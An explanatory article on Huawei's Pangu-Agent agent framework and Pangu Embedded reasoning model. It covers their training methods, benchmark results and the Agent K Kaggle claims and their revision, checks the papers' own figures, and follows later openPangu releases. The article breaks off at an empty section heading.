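# Huawei's Pangu-Agent and Pangu Embedded: how they work and how their claims were checked

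## What are Pangu-Agent and Pangu Embedded, and who made them?

Pangu-Agent and Pangu Embedded are artificial-intelligence projects from Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and chips. Pangu-Agent, from December 2023, is a software framework that takes another developer's language model, makes it work through a task in steps, and trains it on the results. Pangu Embedded, from May 2025, is a language model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It can answer immediately or reason at length first.

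Pangu-Agent and Pangu Embedded are separate Huawei projects, and neither runs on the other. *Pangu-Agent* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of instructing seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of OpenChat, Vicuna and Mistral. It used an eighth, the smallest Llama 2, for reinforcement learning. None of these is a Pangu model. *Pangu Embedded* (Chen, Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) credits 69 people, none of whom was among the sixteen who wrote *Pangu-Agent*. Both projects explore how to get a model to think before it answers or acts.

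### The terms

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It predicts one token, appends it to the text and predicts the next, so a long answer takes more computing than a short one. The prompt is the text the model starts from, such as a question, perhaps with instructions, worked examples or the record of a conversation. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. It often helps on problems with several steps, but it uses more tokens.

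An agent is a program that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and observing what happens. In an agent built around a language model, software describes the situation in a text prompt, the model replies with an action such as "open the fridge", and the software carries it out. The next prompt describes the new situation.

Most of the work in both projects went into training a model further after its first, general training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers or, for an agent, whole sequences of actions that ended well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts instead, and training shifts it towards those that score higher. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate examples written by a stronger "teacher" model. A developer that releases open weights puts the model's parameters up for download, so that outsiders can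 run, alter and test the model themselves. The developer may not release the training data or the code that produced the model.

### The teams

Pangu-Agent came from the London group of Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's artificial intelligence research division. Eleven of the sixteen authors give the lab as their affiliation, one of them jointly with University College London. Of the other five, four were at University College London and one was at Oxford. Four of those five did the work as interns at Huawei, so this was more a company project with academic help than an equal partnership.

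The 2025 report is signed "Pangu Team, Huawei" and lists 24 core contributors and 45 others. The last core contributor listed is Yunhe Wang, who joined Noah's Ark Lab as an intern in 2017 and rose to be its director. Wang connects the second project to the same lab as the first, though not necessarily to the same people. Wang has since left Huawei after nearly nine years, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy*. Wang's new AI agent start-up had reached a valuation of $100 million by June 2026, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei Ex-Staff Draw Capital as AI Agent Startup Secures Angel Funding*.

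Pangu is Huawei's brand for its large AI models. Huawei launched it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and also worked on image recognition and scientific computing, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit*. Pangu Embedded is one of the small Pangu models. It uses the same general training data and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as the larger Pangu Ultra.

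The family also shows what Huawei's Ascend chips can do. These are neural processing units (NPUs), which do the work that most of the industry does on Nvidia's graphics processors. Chen and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning on 1,024 of them. They complain that existing software for such training was built around graphics processors, and they present their own Ascend software as a separate result. Pangu-Agent was not meant to showcase Ascend, and its developers sped up text generation with routines written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Open Source For You's *huawei open sources 505b openpangu ai drops weights and code* (2026) points out that earlier Ascend chips reportedly contained processor dies made by TSMC of Taiwan and memory from Samsung, so Ascend is not quite the all-Chinese product its branding implies.

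### What each project set out to fix

Christianos and colleagues found fault with the two usual ways to build an agent in 2023. Classic reinforcement learning trains one function that maps what the agent perceives straight to an action. It has produced champion board-game players, but the function starts with no general knowledge, needs a great deal of experience, and rarely carries over to another task. The newer way was to wrap a ready-made language model, which already has general knowledge, in a framework such as AutoGPT or LangChain. The authors argue that these frameworks fixed the order of reasoning steps and left the model unchanged, so an agent that failed at an unfamiliar task had no way to improve at it.

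The paper's comparison with ten other frameworks supports half of this claim. According to the paper, none of the ten could fine-tune the underlying model, either by imitation or by reward. The case is weaker on fixed reasoning, because the same table lists two of the ten, AGENTS and AutoGen, as letting the user customise the sequence of steps. The claim to novelty therefore rests mostly on the training. Pangu-Agent addresses both limits by letting the user arrange the thinking steps freely and then training the model on the agent's own successful attempts.

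By 2025 attention had shifted to reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These models were accurate but expensive to run, which Chen and colleagues attribute to their size and the length of their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and a single hard problem can take more than 32,000 tokens of reasoning, with the model running once for each token.

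The argument from size needs qualifying, because DeepSeek-R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the network into many specialised parts and uses only a few of them at a time. All the parameters must still sit in memory, but each token takes far less computing than if the model used them all. The argument from length holds up better. Even Huawei's own Pangu Embedded, without its mechanism for choosing between short and long answers, used an average of 2,721 tokens per problem on a set of grade-school arithmetic exercises. As a remedy, the team proposed a model small enough for edge computing, meaning machines close to the user instead of a distant data centre, with a fast mode for routine questions and a slow mode for hard ones.

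### The tests

Both teams measured their work on benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Test | What the model has to do | Project |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Complete household chores in a house that exists only as text, such as heating some food and putting it on a table | Pangu-Agent |
| BabyAI | Move about a small grid world and follow an instruction, such as picking up a key of a given colour | Pangu-Agent |
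| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems in arithmetic | Both |
| MATH-500 | Solve 500 problems at the level of school mathematics competitions | Pangu Embedded |
| AIME 2024 | Solve the 30 problems of a selective American school competition; every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 | Pangu Embedded |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to resist a web search | Pangu Embedded |
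| LiveCodeBench | Write programs for recent contest problems; test cases check whether they work | Pangu Embedded |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with up to ten options each | Pangu Embedded |
| ArenaHard | Respond to 500 open-ended requests; another language model judges the responses against those of a reference model | Pangu Embedded |

The 2023 paper adds three more tasks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article; WebShop, a simulated online shop; and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Christianos and colleagues ran each combination of task, method and model three times in these comparisons and reported the average and spread.

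AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The Pangu Team repeated each small test until it had at least 500 answers, which for AIME means 17 passes through the same problems. Repetition reduces the effect of chance on the score, but the score still covers only 30 problems. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems, so testers can rule out memorised solutions by choosing problems published after a model's training. Huawei's report used problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from other periods. ArenaHard has no answer key. A model judges the answers, so the scores depend on which model is used.

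### From Pangu 5.5 to openPangu 2.1

Huawei presented Pangu 5.5, including a model with 718 billion parameters, at its developer conference on 20 June 2025, a month after the Pangu Embedded report, according to the Wikipedia article *Huawei PanGu*. The same article dates the open release of the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models to 30 June, but Huawei only announced the 7B model that day. The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series* reported that the 72B weights were already available to download and that Huawei promised the 7B "soon". Huawei later released the 7B model as openPangu-Embedded-7B, then updated it to V1.1.

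Huawei then extended fast and slow thinking to other models in the family. On 15 October 2025 it released openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1, a mixture-of-experts model that combines both modes, as open source. The date comes from Huawei's developer site for Ascend, in 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025). The instructions there call for at least 32 Ascend cards, so the model is far too large for the edge devices that Pangu Embedded was meant for. Two more reasoning models, openPangu-R-7B-2512 and openPangu-R-72B-2512, are dated December 2025 in their names. Both have fast and slow modes, and Huawei's published results for them include tests of how well an agent uses software tools.

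By then, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, was in charge of the Pangu family. He said in June 2026 that he had taken over the previous autumn, and conceded that Pangu had not performed well enough. Pangu had also lost standing outside the company. DIGITIMES reports that Chinese academics and open-source developers had questioned whether parts of it were too similar to other open models, and that Huawei denied the accusation.

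Yu's relaunch was openPangu 2.0, which Huawei presented in Shenzhen on 12 June 2026, a date confirmed by the city's website, Shenzhen Government Online. The smaller version, Flash, has 92 billion parameters and uses 6 billion per token, while the larger, Pro, has 505 billion and uses 18 billion. Pro is modest in size for a company that makes its own AI chips, and smaller than the previous year's 718-billion-parameter model. Yu said this was because most of the computing power had gone to other Chinese companies and Huawei had kept little for itself, as reported in IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026).

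*华为盘古2.0，全栈开源* (李, 2026) reports that the weights of Flash followed on 30 June and those of Pro on 31 July. On 28 September Huawei released the training code. Huawei's technical report describes the 2.0 series as built for long agent tasks, and the reinforcement-learning code can train a model over several turns of reasoning and acting. Christianos and colleagues had done that in 2023 using another company's model, Llama. Huawei built the new code around VERL, an open-source framework that began at ByteDance, rather than on Pangu-Agent.

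It is harder to judge from Huawei's own account how good the 2.0 models are, because the technical report gives figures only for Flash and Pro, not for rival models, as 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) observed. The article's headline described Yu's ambition of being first in the world as "still some distance" away.

Huawei Cloud sold access to the 2.0 models for only a short time. On 1 November 2026 it announced that it would stop selling access to both on 6 November and shut them down on 30 November. It recommended replacing them with two models from other Chinese developers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for Flash and GLM-5.3 for Pro, according to IT之家's *华为云openPangu两款模型11月6日停售* (2026). New customers could then buy neither 2.0 nor a successor until 15 November, when Huawei Cloud announced openPangu-2.1-Pro, with improvements aimed at building agents, writing code and running more efficiently.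 每日经济新闻's *开源盘古模型openPangu-2.1-Pro正式上线华为云* (2026) reported this from the company's own channel. The 2.0 services closed on schedule on 30 November, according to IT之家's *2.1-Pro 接棒* (2026), but anyone who downloaded the 2.0 weights can still run them.

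## How does Pangu-Agent work, and what did its experiments show?

Pangu-Agent divides what an agent does into two kinds of function. An extrinsic function chooses an action and carries it out in the environment. An intrinsic function changes only the agent's memory, for example by storing an observation, writing down a thought or reflecting on a mistake. The user decides which intrinsic functions run before each action and in what order, an arrangement Christianos and colleagues call structured reasoning.

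### The objective and the action step

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy, written π, that earns as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Pangu-Agent widens the search to include the intrinsic functions, written μ:

maximise over π and μ: E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over many attempts. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In principle, the agent learns how to think as well as what to do, because useful thoughts lead to actions that earn more reward.

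The intrinsic functions are nested, so each one works on the memory that the previous one produced. If Mₜ₋₁ is the memory from the last step and oₜ is the new observation, three functions in a row give:

Mₜ = μ₃(μ₂(μ₁(Mₜ₋₁, oₜ)))

In the action step, the prompt uses the observation and the updated memory, and a parser turns the model's sampled reply into an action the environment accepts. An intrinsic function can also call the model, but it stores the result in memory and does not change the environment.

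Take a simple ALFWorld scene, a room with a desk, a chair and a lamp, where the agent has to find a notebook. One turn could run like this:

1. The first intrinsic function copies the description of the room into memory.
2. The second asks the model whether to think first or act at once. Suppose the model chooses to think.
3. The third asks for a thought. The model writes that the notebook is probably on the desk, and the framework stores this.
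4. The extrinsic function puts the task, the description and the thought into a prompt. The model replies "go to desk", the parser extracts the command, and ALFWorld returns a description of what is on the desk.

The next turn starts with that description. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it completes the chore and 0 otherwise. This single action took three calls to the model, so structured reasoning requires extra computation even before any training. A short configuration file sets the order of the steps, and adding a reflection step takes one more entry.

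### Credit for whole actions

Pangu-Agent trains the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes the model more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. A critic, which is an extra output on the language model, provides the expectation by predicting how much reward is still to come. The difference between the outcome and the expectation is called the advantage.

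A language model produces tokens, but the environment responds only to complete actions. The paper's example is the command "Move Right", which consists of three tokens: "Move", a space and "Right". Nothing happens in the game after "Move", so there is no sensible way to judge that token separately. Pangu-Agent therefore calculates the advantage for the whole action and gives the same value to all three tokens:

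Aₜ = Σₙ (λγ)^(σ(n) − σ(t)) × δ(σ(n))

δ(k) = r(k+1) + γV(k+1) − V(k)

The function σ converts a token's position into the number of the action it belongs to. The sum includes only positions from t onwards that hold the last token of an action. V(k) is the critic's prediction just before action k, so δ(k) measures how much better or worse things went than predicted. The setting λ controls how much weight later values of δ get. "Move", the space and "Right" share one action number, and the sum has the same terms for each, so the formula gives them the same advantage. The discount also counts actions instead of tokens, so a longer command does not cause the reward to be discounted more.

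### Does more elaborate reasoning help?

The first set of experiments involved no training. Christianos and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, changing only how the agent prompted the model. Four of the methods were simple: asking directly, asking the model to think step by step, showing it solved examples, and showing it examples with the reasoning written out. The last method, few-shot chain of thought, had the highest average of the four with every model.

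Showing a model solved examples without reasoning could lower its accuracy. GPT-3.5 scored 69.2% on GSM8K when asked directly but 35.0% after seeing examples that contained only final answers, because it copied their format and skipped the reasoning.

The other five methods, which the paper calls composite, add more steps. The paper concludes that they tend to outperform the simple ones. As a check, the table below compares each composite method with few-shot chain of thought, using only the tasks for which the paper reports both.

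| Composite method | What it adds | Tasks compared | Models with a higher average than few-shot chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Asks five times and takes the most common answer | 5 | 6 of 7 |
| SwiftSage | Uses a small model for quick actions and a stronger one for planning when the agent is stuck | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| ReAct | Lets the model take a separate thinking step before it acts | 6 | 0 of 7 |
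| Reflect | Has the model review its past actions at every step | 6 | 0 of 7 |
| Least-to-most | Breaks the question into smaller questions | 3 | 0 of 7 |

This comparison contradicts the paper's conclusion. ReAct and Reflect beat direct prompting with six of the seven models, but a prompt with a few worked examples did better than either and needed fewer calls. With GPT-3.5, few-shot chain of thought averaged 49.9, ReAct 45.8 and Reflect 34.0.

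The evidence is strongest for self-consistency, which raised OpenChat-3.5's score from 51.2 to 57.6 on the five tasks other than HumanEval, although its lead with Llama 2-70B was only 0.2 points. It also takes five times as much computation. SwiftSage raised Llama 2-70B's score from 15.1 to 23.5 on the three multi-step tasks, but some of that gain may come from the stronger model used for planning.

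Reflect did especially badly on WebShop, where GPT-3.5's score fell from 38.9 to 0.9. Shop pages are long, and the framework has to cut the prompt to fit the model's limit, so every added reflection leaves less room for the page. The result is weak evidence about Reflexion, the published method that inspired Reflect, because Reflect lacks Reflexion's ability to carry lessons from one attempt to the next.

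Tree search, which explores several lines of reasoning before choosing one, gave similarly mixed results. GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K fell from 69.2% to between 61.4% and 65.5%, depending on the search method. The score of a Llama 2-7B model with a trained evaluator rose from 41.4% to about 54%. Search helps only if the system can distinguish good lines of reasoning from bad ones, and GPT-3.5 evaluated its own reasoning poorly.

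Adding a second agent did not help much either. In two-agent versions of GSM8K and HumanEval, one model played a student or intern who could ask an expert for help. The best GPT-3.5 score fell from 69.2% to 59.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 36.6% on HumanEval. The researchers attribute the drops to errors that build up as the agents talk. Some scores improved, such as that of OpenChat-3.5 with direct prompting, which rose from 37.6% to 55.1% on GSM8K.

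The researchers also had pairs of models play five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. Pairs of GPT-4, Llama 2-7B and OpenChat-3.5 agents defected almost every time. GPT-3.5, playing against itself, defected in about half of its moves. Game theory predicts constant defection when both players know which round is the last.

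### What training added

Training made a much larger difference than prompting. In the first experiment, the team collected OpenChat-3.5's attempts at ALFWorld chores with several prompting methods, discarded the failures and fine-tuned the model on the best successful attempts. They then repeated the process with the improved model. Success on chores held out from training rose from 27% with few-shot chain of thought to 45%, 68% and 82% over three rounds.

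The second experiment used the smaller and weaker Llama 2-7B. It first imitated successful attempts by OpenChat-3.5, then practised with reinforcement learning. The team trained a separate copy for each task and tested it on 50 held-out episodes:

| Task | Untrained | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0% | 50% | 88% | 4% |
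| BabyAI, go to an object | 28% | 75% | 91% | 87% |
| BabyAI, go to a red or blue ball | 4% | 21% | 77% | 69% |

The last column shows that imitation matters most when the untrained model never succeeds. Untrained Llama never completed an ALFWorld chore, and the reward comes only on completion, so reinforcement learning had almost no reward to learn from. On the two BabyAI tasks, the untrained model occasionally succeeded. Reinforcement learning could build on those successes and came within eight points of the full procedure.

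The 88% and 82% results don't prove that reinforcement learning beats repeated imitation, because they come from different base models. The 88% figure is also based on only 50 episodes, 44 of them successful. Its standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from the high seventies to the mid-nineties. Unlike the prompting results, the training results come without any measure of spread between runs. The jump from 0% to 50% to 88% is far too big to be noise, but differences of a few points could be.

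### The gap between the theory and the test

Under Pangu-Agent's objective, the agent should learn its intrinsic functions together with its policy, but the Llama experiments did not do this. Before training, the team removed the written thoughts from the demonstrations, leaving only observations and actions. The remaining intrinsic functions ordered the contents of memory and shortened the oldest entries when the prompt grew too long. The trained agent that reached 88% therefore did not reason in writing before it acted.

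The team left the thoughts out of the training data because training on full records that included them took a lot of compute, and the improvement soon levelled off. The team still used structured reasoning to generate the demonstrations. OpenChat-3.5 completed 4% of the ALFWorld chores with direct prompting and 27% with few-shot chain of thought, so prompting for thoughts yielded many more successful examples to train on. But the paper doesn't compare a Llama model trained with thoughts to one trained without them, and it leaves joint training of the intrinsic functions and the policy to future work.

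The OpenChat experiment is closer to the theory because that model kept writing thoughts, which training could improve, but the user had still fixed the sequence of reasoning steps beforehand. The experiments don't demonstrate the full objective. They support the more modest claim that prompting can produce good examples, and that a small model can learn from them and then improve through practice.

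### One model for both worlds

Christianos and colleagues also trained a single Llama 2-7B on ALFWorld and ten BabyAI tasks together. It reached 82% on ALFWorld, against 88% for the specialist trained only on that task. On the two BabyAI tasks that had their own specialists, it scored 93% and 83%, against the specialists' 91% and 77%. Christianos and colleagues see these gains as a clear benefit of mixed training, but with 50 episodes per task they amount to about one and three extra successes.

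The paper reports an average of 58.7% on BabyAI, but its table gives 60.5% over all 18 tasks. The model averaged 73.7% on the ten tasks in its training mix and 44% on the eight it had not trained on. Untrained Llama averaged about 7% on those eight, so some of the skill carried over.

The model's training carried over unevenly to unfamiliar tasks. It scored 87% on an unfamiliar version of finding a red ball, which closely resembles a task it had practised, but 1% on placing one object next to another in a new setting. Its score stayed at zero on one practised task, unlocking a door and picking up an object behind it, because OpenChat-3.5 had produced no successful attempts to imitate.

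### ALFWorld since 2023

Later results support the finding that a small trained model can outperform a large untrained one on ALFWorld. *VICT* (2026) lists 48.0% for GPT-4o and 60.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither trained for the task. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model about a fifth the size of Llama 2-7B, rises from 4.1% to 72.8% after training with GRPO, a newer algorithm that has no critic and instead compares several attempts at the same task. The same model reaches 86.7% with GiGPO, which also compares individual actions taken from the same situation. Assigning credit to the right action, the problem that Pangu-Agent's formula addressed, still improves results.

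By November 2026, *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) had raised the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's score to 90.1% and the 7-billion-parameter version's to 96.1%. Pangu-Agent's 88% was a strong result for 2023, but a much smaller model can now match it. Tests also tend to be larger now. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses 140 games in familiar settings and 134 in unfamiliar ones. Its training ran on eight Huawei Ascend 910C chips.

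Newer models can still score low on ALFWorld with plain ReAct prompting. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), Gemma-4-26B scored 20.1% and Qwen3.5-9B 14.9%. Larger models and better planning can raise scores. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-235B scored 61% with ReAct and 97% with the paper's graph-based planning method. The 2023 prompting study found little benefit from elaborate reasoning, but that finding applies only to the models and methods of its time.

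### Agent K and the grandmaster claim

The 2023 paper includes sample configuration files and code fragments that show how to use Pangu-Agent, but they are not enough to rerun its experiments. The London group's most visible follow-up was Agent K, a program that enters data-science competitions on the website Kaggle. Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*, present it as an extension of their structured reasoning framework. Six of Pangu-Agent's sixteen authors worked on Agent K.

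Agent K keeps Pangu-Agent's intrinsic and extrinsic functions but does not train its language model, Qwen2.5-72B. This was a considerable change of direction, because the ability to train the model had been Pangu-Agent's main advance over its rivals. Agent K instead learns by storing successful code and experience in a long-term database and retrieving them for later problems. Given a competition's web address, it prepares the data, builds and tunes a predictive model, and submits the result.

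The title's claim is based on 65 competitions, in which Agent K earned the equivalent of six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals. Grosnit and colleagues take five golds as the standard for a grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank. But they applied Kaggle's medal formula even to contests where Kaggle gives no medals. Two of the six golds came from Kaggle's Playground series of practice contests. Another came from a university course project with 37 teams, where the top 10% is only three teams.

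The paper's own rating placed Agent K in the top 38% among 5,856 people who had entered at least three of the same competitions. The abstract calls this comparable to Kaggle's "Expert" level, two ranks below grandmaster.

The team later scaled back its claim. In September 2025 it revised the paper, removing "grandmaster" from the title and separating contests that award real medals from the rest. The new version, *Kolb-Based Experiential Learning for Generalist Agents with Human-Level Kaggle Data Science Performance*, covers 81 competitions. In the medal contests, Agent K would have won four golds and four silvers, one gold short of the team's earlier standard. Its rating improved to the top 18% of 7,311 competitors, just above the median for Masters, the rank below grandmaster. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) uses this rating to describe Agent K.

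The revision also acknowledges that Agent K had an advantage over its human opponents, because the competitions were over and it could use models that had not existed when people entered. Without the submissions that relied on such models, its total of real and equivalent medals falls from 29 to 19. The language model's training data might also have included winning solutions. As evidence against this, the revision cites two contests that ended after the training data's cutoff date, in which Agent K beat more than 88% of participants.

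One experiment in the revision directly addresses whether the intrinsic functions help. It compared an agent that started with summaries of its earlier, guided attempts with one that started from nothing. Given the same time to explore, the agent with summaries finished 19 percentage points higher on average. When the other agent also got the time needed to prepare the summaries, the lead shrank to about five points, which was not statistically significant.

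Language-model agents have since helped a competitor win a live Kaggle contest, the March 2026 Playground competition on predicting which telephone customers would leave. The winner, who described the method for NVIDIA, guided the agents as they ran the experiments. The winning entry combined 150 predictive models chosen from 850.

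## How was Pangu Embedded trained to think fast and slow?

Huawei first trained Pangu Embedded to imitate examples, then used reinforcement learning, the same order as for the best-scoring agent in the Pangu-Agent experiments. The resulting model reasoned at length about everything. A second stage taught it to give short answers too, when the user asks for them or when a question looks easy.

### Imitation in rounds

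The team gathered questions from public collections, industry users and its own pre-training text. It removed near-duplicates and used compression software to keep the set varied, because repetitive text compresses more. A teacher model, which *Pangu Embedded* does not name, then wrote the answers. When a question had several correct solutions, the team could keep the shortest. *Pangu Embedded* also gives a second description of this step, in which the Pangu Embedded model writes the answers itself, and does not reconcile the two accounts.

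The team chose the examples for each round according to how well the student model was doing. The student attempts each question k times, and the question's difficulty, C, is the share of attempts it gets wrong:

C = 1 − (correct attempts / k)

If 5 of 8 attempts are right, the question scores 0.375. A question the student always solves scores 0, and one it never solves scores 1. The chance of selecting a question then follows a bell curve:

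P(C) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) × exp(−(C − μ)² / 2σ²)

The team set the centre, μ, slightly below 0.5, which favours questions that the student solves a little more than half the time. The team does not report the width, σ. Because μ stays fixed while the student improves, questions that were too hard in one round can be favoured in a later one.

An early trial on AIME 2024 supports some kind of selection by difficulty. Training on a balanced mix of easy and hard questions scored 50.4%, against 48.8% for a mostly hard mix, 45.4% for a mostly easy one and 43.3% for the whole unselected set. The lead over no selection equals about two AIME problems, but the lead over the mostly hard mix is only half a problem. In a second trial, a medium mix leaning towards easy did best, and leaving out either the hardest or the easiest questions lowered the score. The team also reports final results on AIME 2024, so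 using it to compare training recipes could slightly inflate those results.

Changing the questions every round creates a risk that the model forgets what it learned earlier. To reduce this, the team merged each round's checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, into the model from the round before:

Θₜ = Θₜ₋₁ + λₜ × (1/Nₜ) × Σᵢ (Θₜ,ᵢ − Θₜ₋₁)

Here Θₜ₋₁ are the parameters of the previous merged model, and Θₜ,ᵢ are those of the i-th of the current round's Nₜ checkpoints. The formula averages the checkpoints' changes from the previous merged model and applies a fraction λₜ of that average. With λₜ = 1, the result is the average of the new checkpoints, and with λₜ = 0.5 it is halfway between the previous merged model and that average.

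The AIME score rose from 50.4 to 53.8 to 57.3 over three rounds, and further rounds added little. Without merging, the model scored 54.6. Merging therefore added 2.7 points on AIME, along with 4.0 on LiveCodeBench and 1.0 on GPQA Diamond, a modest gain on each of these benchmarks.

### Practice for reward

Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on tens of thousands of long worked solutions, so that it could already follow instructions and check for errors. It then used GRPO, which scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question:

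advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answers considerably more likely and the wrong ones somewhat less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

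If all eight answers to a question are right, every advantage is zero. The standard formula would still penalize the model for drifting from a fixed reference model, so the question would only pull the model back toward that reference. The team's version skips such questions, as well as those where all eight answers earn the same low reward.

The model has to write all eight answers before the software can discard them, so very easy and very hard questions waste computation. If the model gets a question right half the time, all eight results will be the same in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with about two-thirds of cases if it gets the question right 95% of the time. The team therefore mixed easy, medium and hard prompts in a ratio of roughly 1:7:2. According to the section on training settings, each training step used 512 prompts with eight answers each, but the section on hardware lists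 16 answers per prompt.

The rewards come from what the team calls the Multi-source Adaptive Reward System (MARS), which sends each answer to a suitable judge:

- **Mathematics:** a program compares the final answer with the known one by fixed rules. Where the wording is too varied for rules, a language model decides, with a precision of about 95%. About one in twenty of the answers it accepts is therefore wrong.
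- **Code:** the system extracts the program, checks its syntax, runs it and compares the output with test cases. One scale gives −0.8 for a syntax error, −0.5 for failing every test, 0.1 for passing some and 1 for passing all. A second scale rises with the share of tests passed, from −0.5 to 0.5, and still reserves 1 for a complete solution.
- **Open questions:** a model trained to imitate human preferences scores the answer. The system normalises these scores, because the raw numbers vary from prompt to prompt.

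Separate checks penalise bad formatting and repetition.

Training was sensitive to its settings. Updating the model more than twice on the same batch of answers often made rewards fall quickly. The team settled on a sampling temperature, which controls how random word choice is, of 0.9. At 1.0, answers were hard to read and mixed languages, and below 0.6 they varied too little for the model to learn from.

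Training and answer generation shared 1,024 Ascend chips, and another 256 ran the reference model. Answers ranged from about 10,000 to more than 32,000 tokens, so in a fully synchronised system many chips would sit idle until the longest answers were finished. Huawei's scheduler lets parts of the process run ahead on slightly out-of-date data, with a typical limit of four steps. The team reports that this cut idle time by about 30% and changed rewards by less than 1%.

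### Breaking out of loops

The model can also get stuck repeating itself in long answers. To address this, Huawei runs a program that compares stretches of recent text every 2,048 tokens while the model is answering. If they overlap too much, the program inserts a reminder to check for repetition and revise, worded as the model's own thought.

On MATH-500, averaged over eight runs, this reduced the number of repetitive answers from 12.25 to 2.25 and the number cut off at the length limit from 12.63 to 2.38. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 84.8% to 85.3%.

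Repetition was also rare in an outside test of openPangu-Embedded-7B, the version Huawei later released. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Quantization of openPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2*, found endless loops in fewer than 2.5% of its answers to programming exercises. Across the two model sizes they tested, 18% of looping answers were correct, compared with 87% of the others.

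### A switch for the user

The second stage begins with manual control, in which a separate instruction at the start of the prompt tells the model to use "System 1" or "System 2". These names come from the psychological theory that people have a quick, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. To teach the switch, the team trained the slow-thinking model on a mix of short answers labelled System 1 and slow solutions the model had already mastered, now labelled System 2. The team included the slow solutions so that training on short answers wouldn't erase the model's long reasoning.

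The team compared the result with two specialists, each trained for one mode, and with a model trained on all the fast and slow examples simply mixed together:

| Mode | Model | GPQA | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | ArenaHard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Unified | 68.0 | 81.9 | 67.1 | 93.9 | 79.0 |
| Slow | Specialist | 72.2 | 81.8 | 66.7 | 89.7 | 80.9 |
| Slow | Simple mixing | 65.1 | 70.2 | 50.5 | 82.8 | 70.4 |
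| Fast | Unified | 58.0 | 35.8 | 27.2 | 77.0 | 67.2 |
| Fast | Specialist | 55.6 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 79.9 | 70.9 |
| Fast | Simple mixing | 50.4 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 75.2 | 61.8 |

Putting both modes in one model caused little loss in performance. Averaged over the five tests, the unified model scores 0.3 points below the slow specialist and 0.8 points above the fast one, although in slow mode it scores 4.2 points below the slow specialist on GPQA. The report's text says the fast specialist scores higher on LiveCodeBench, but the report's table shows the unified model ahead, 27.2 to 26.1.

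Simple mixing did worse on every test in both modes. The cause is less certain, because the report does not say whether the mixed model had the same reinforcement learning as the unified one. If it did not, some of the gap comes from that difference rather than from the order of the examples.

Independent work gives some support for training on slow examples first. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models either on mixed fast and slow examples from the start or on slow examples first and a mixture afterwards. With 20,000 examples, the slow-first order cut the average length of fast answers on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870. The benefit was mainly shorter fast answers, whereas Huawei reports a 12-point gain in slow-mode accuracy on AIME.

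Wang and colleagues also found that models often keep reasoning in fast mode. When told not to think, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B still wrote phrases such as "wait" in its visible answer and used more than twice as many tokens on AIME as an ordinary model. Pangu Embedded's fast mode seems to do little of this extra reasoning, since Huawei's chart of answer lengths shows that it writes about as much as the fast specialist. Extra reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain why it beats the specialist by seven points on AIME.

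### The unexplained 25 points

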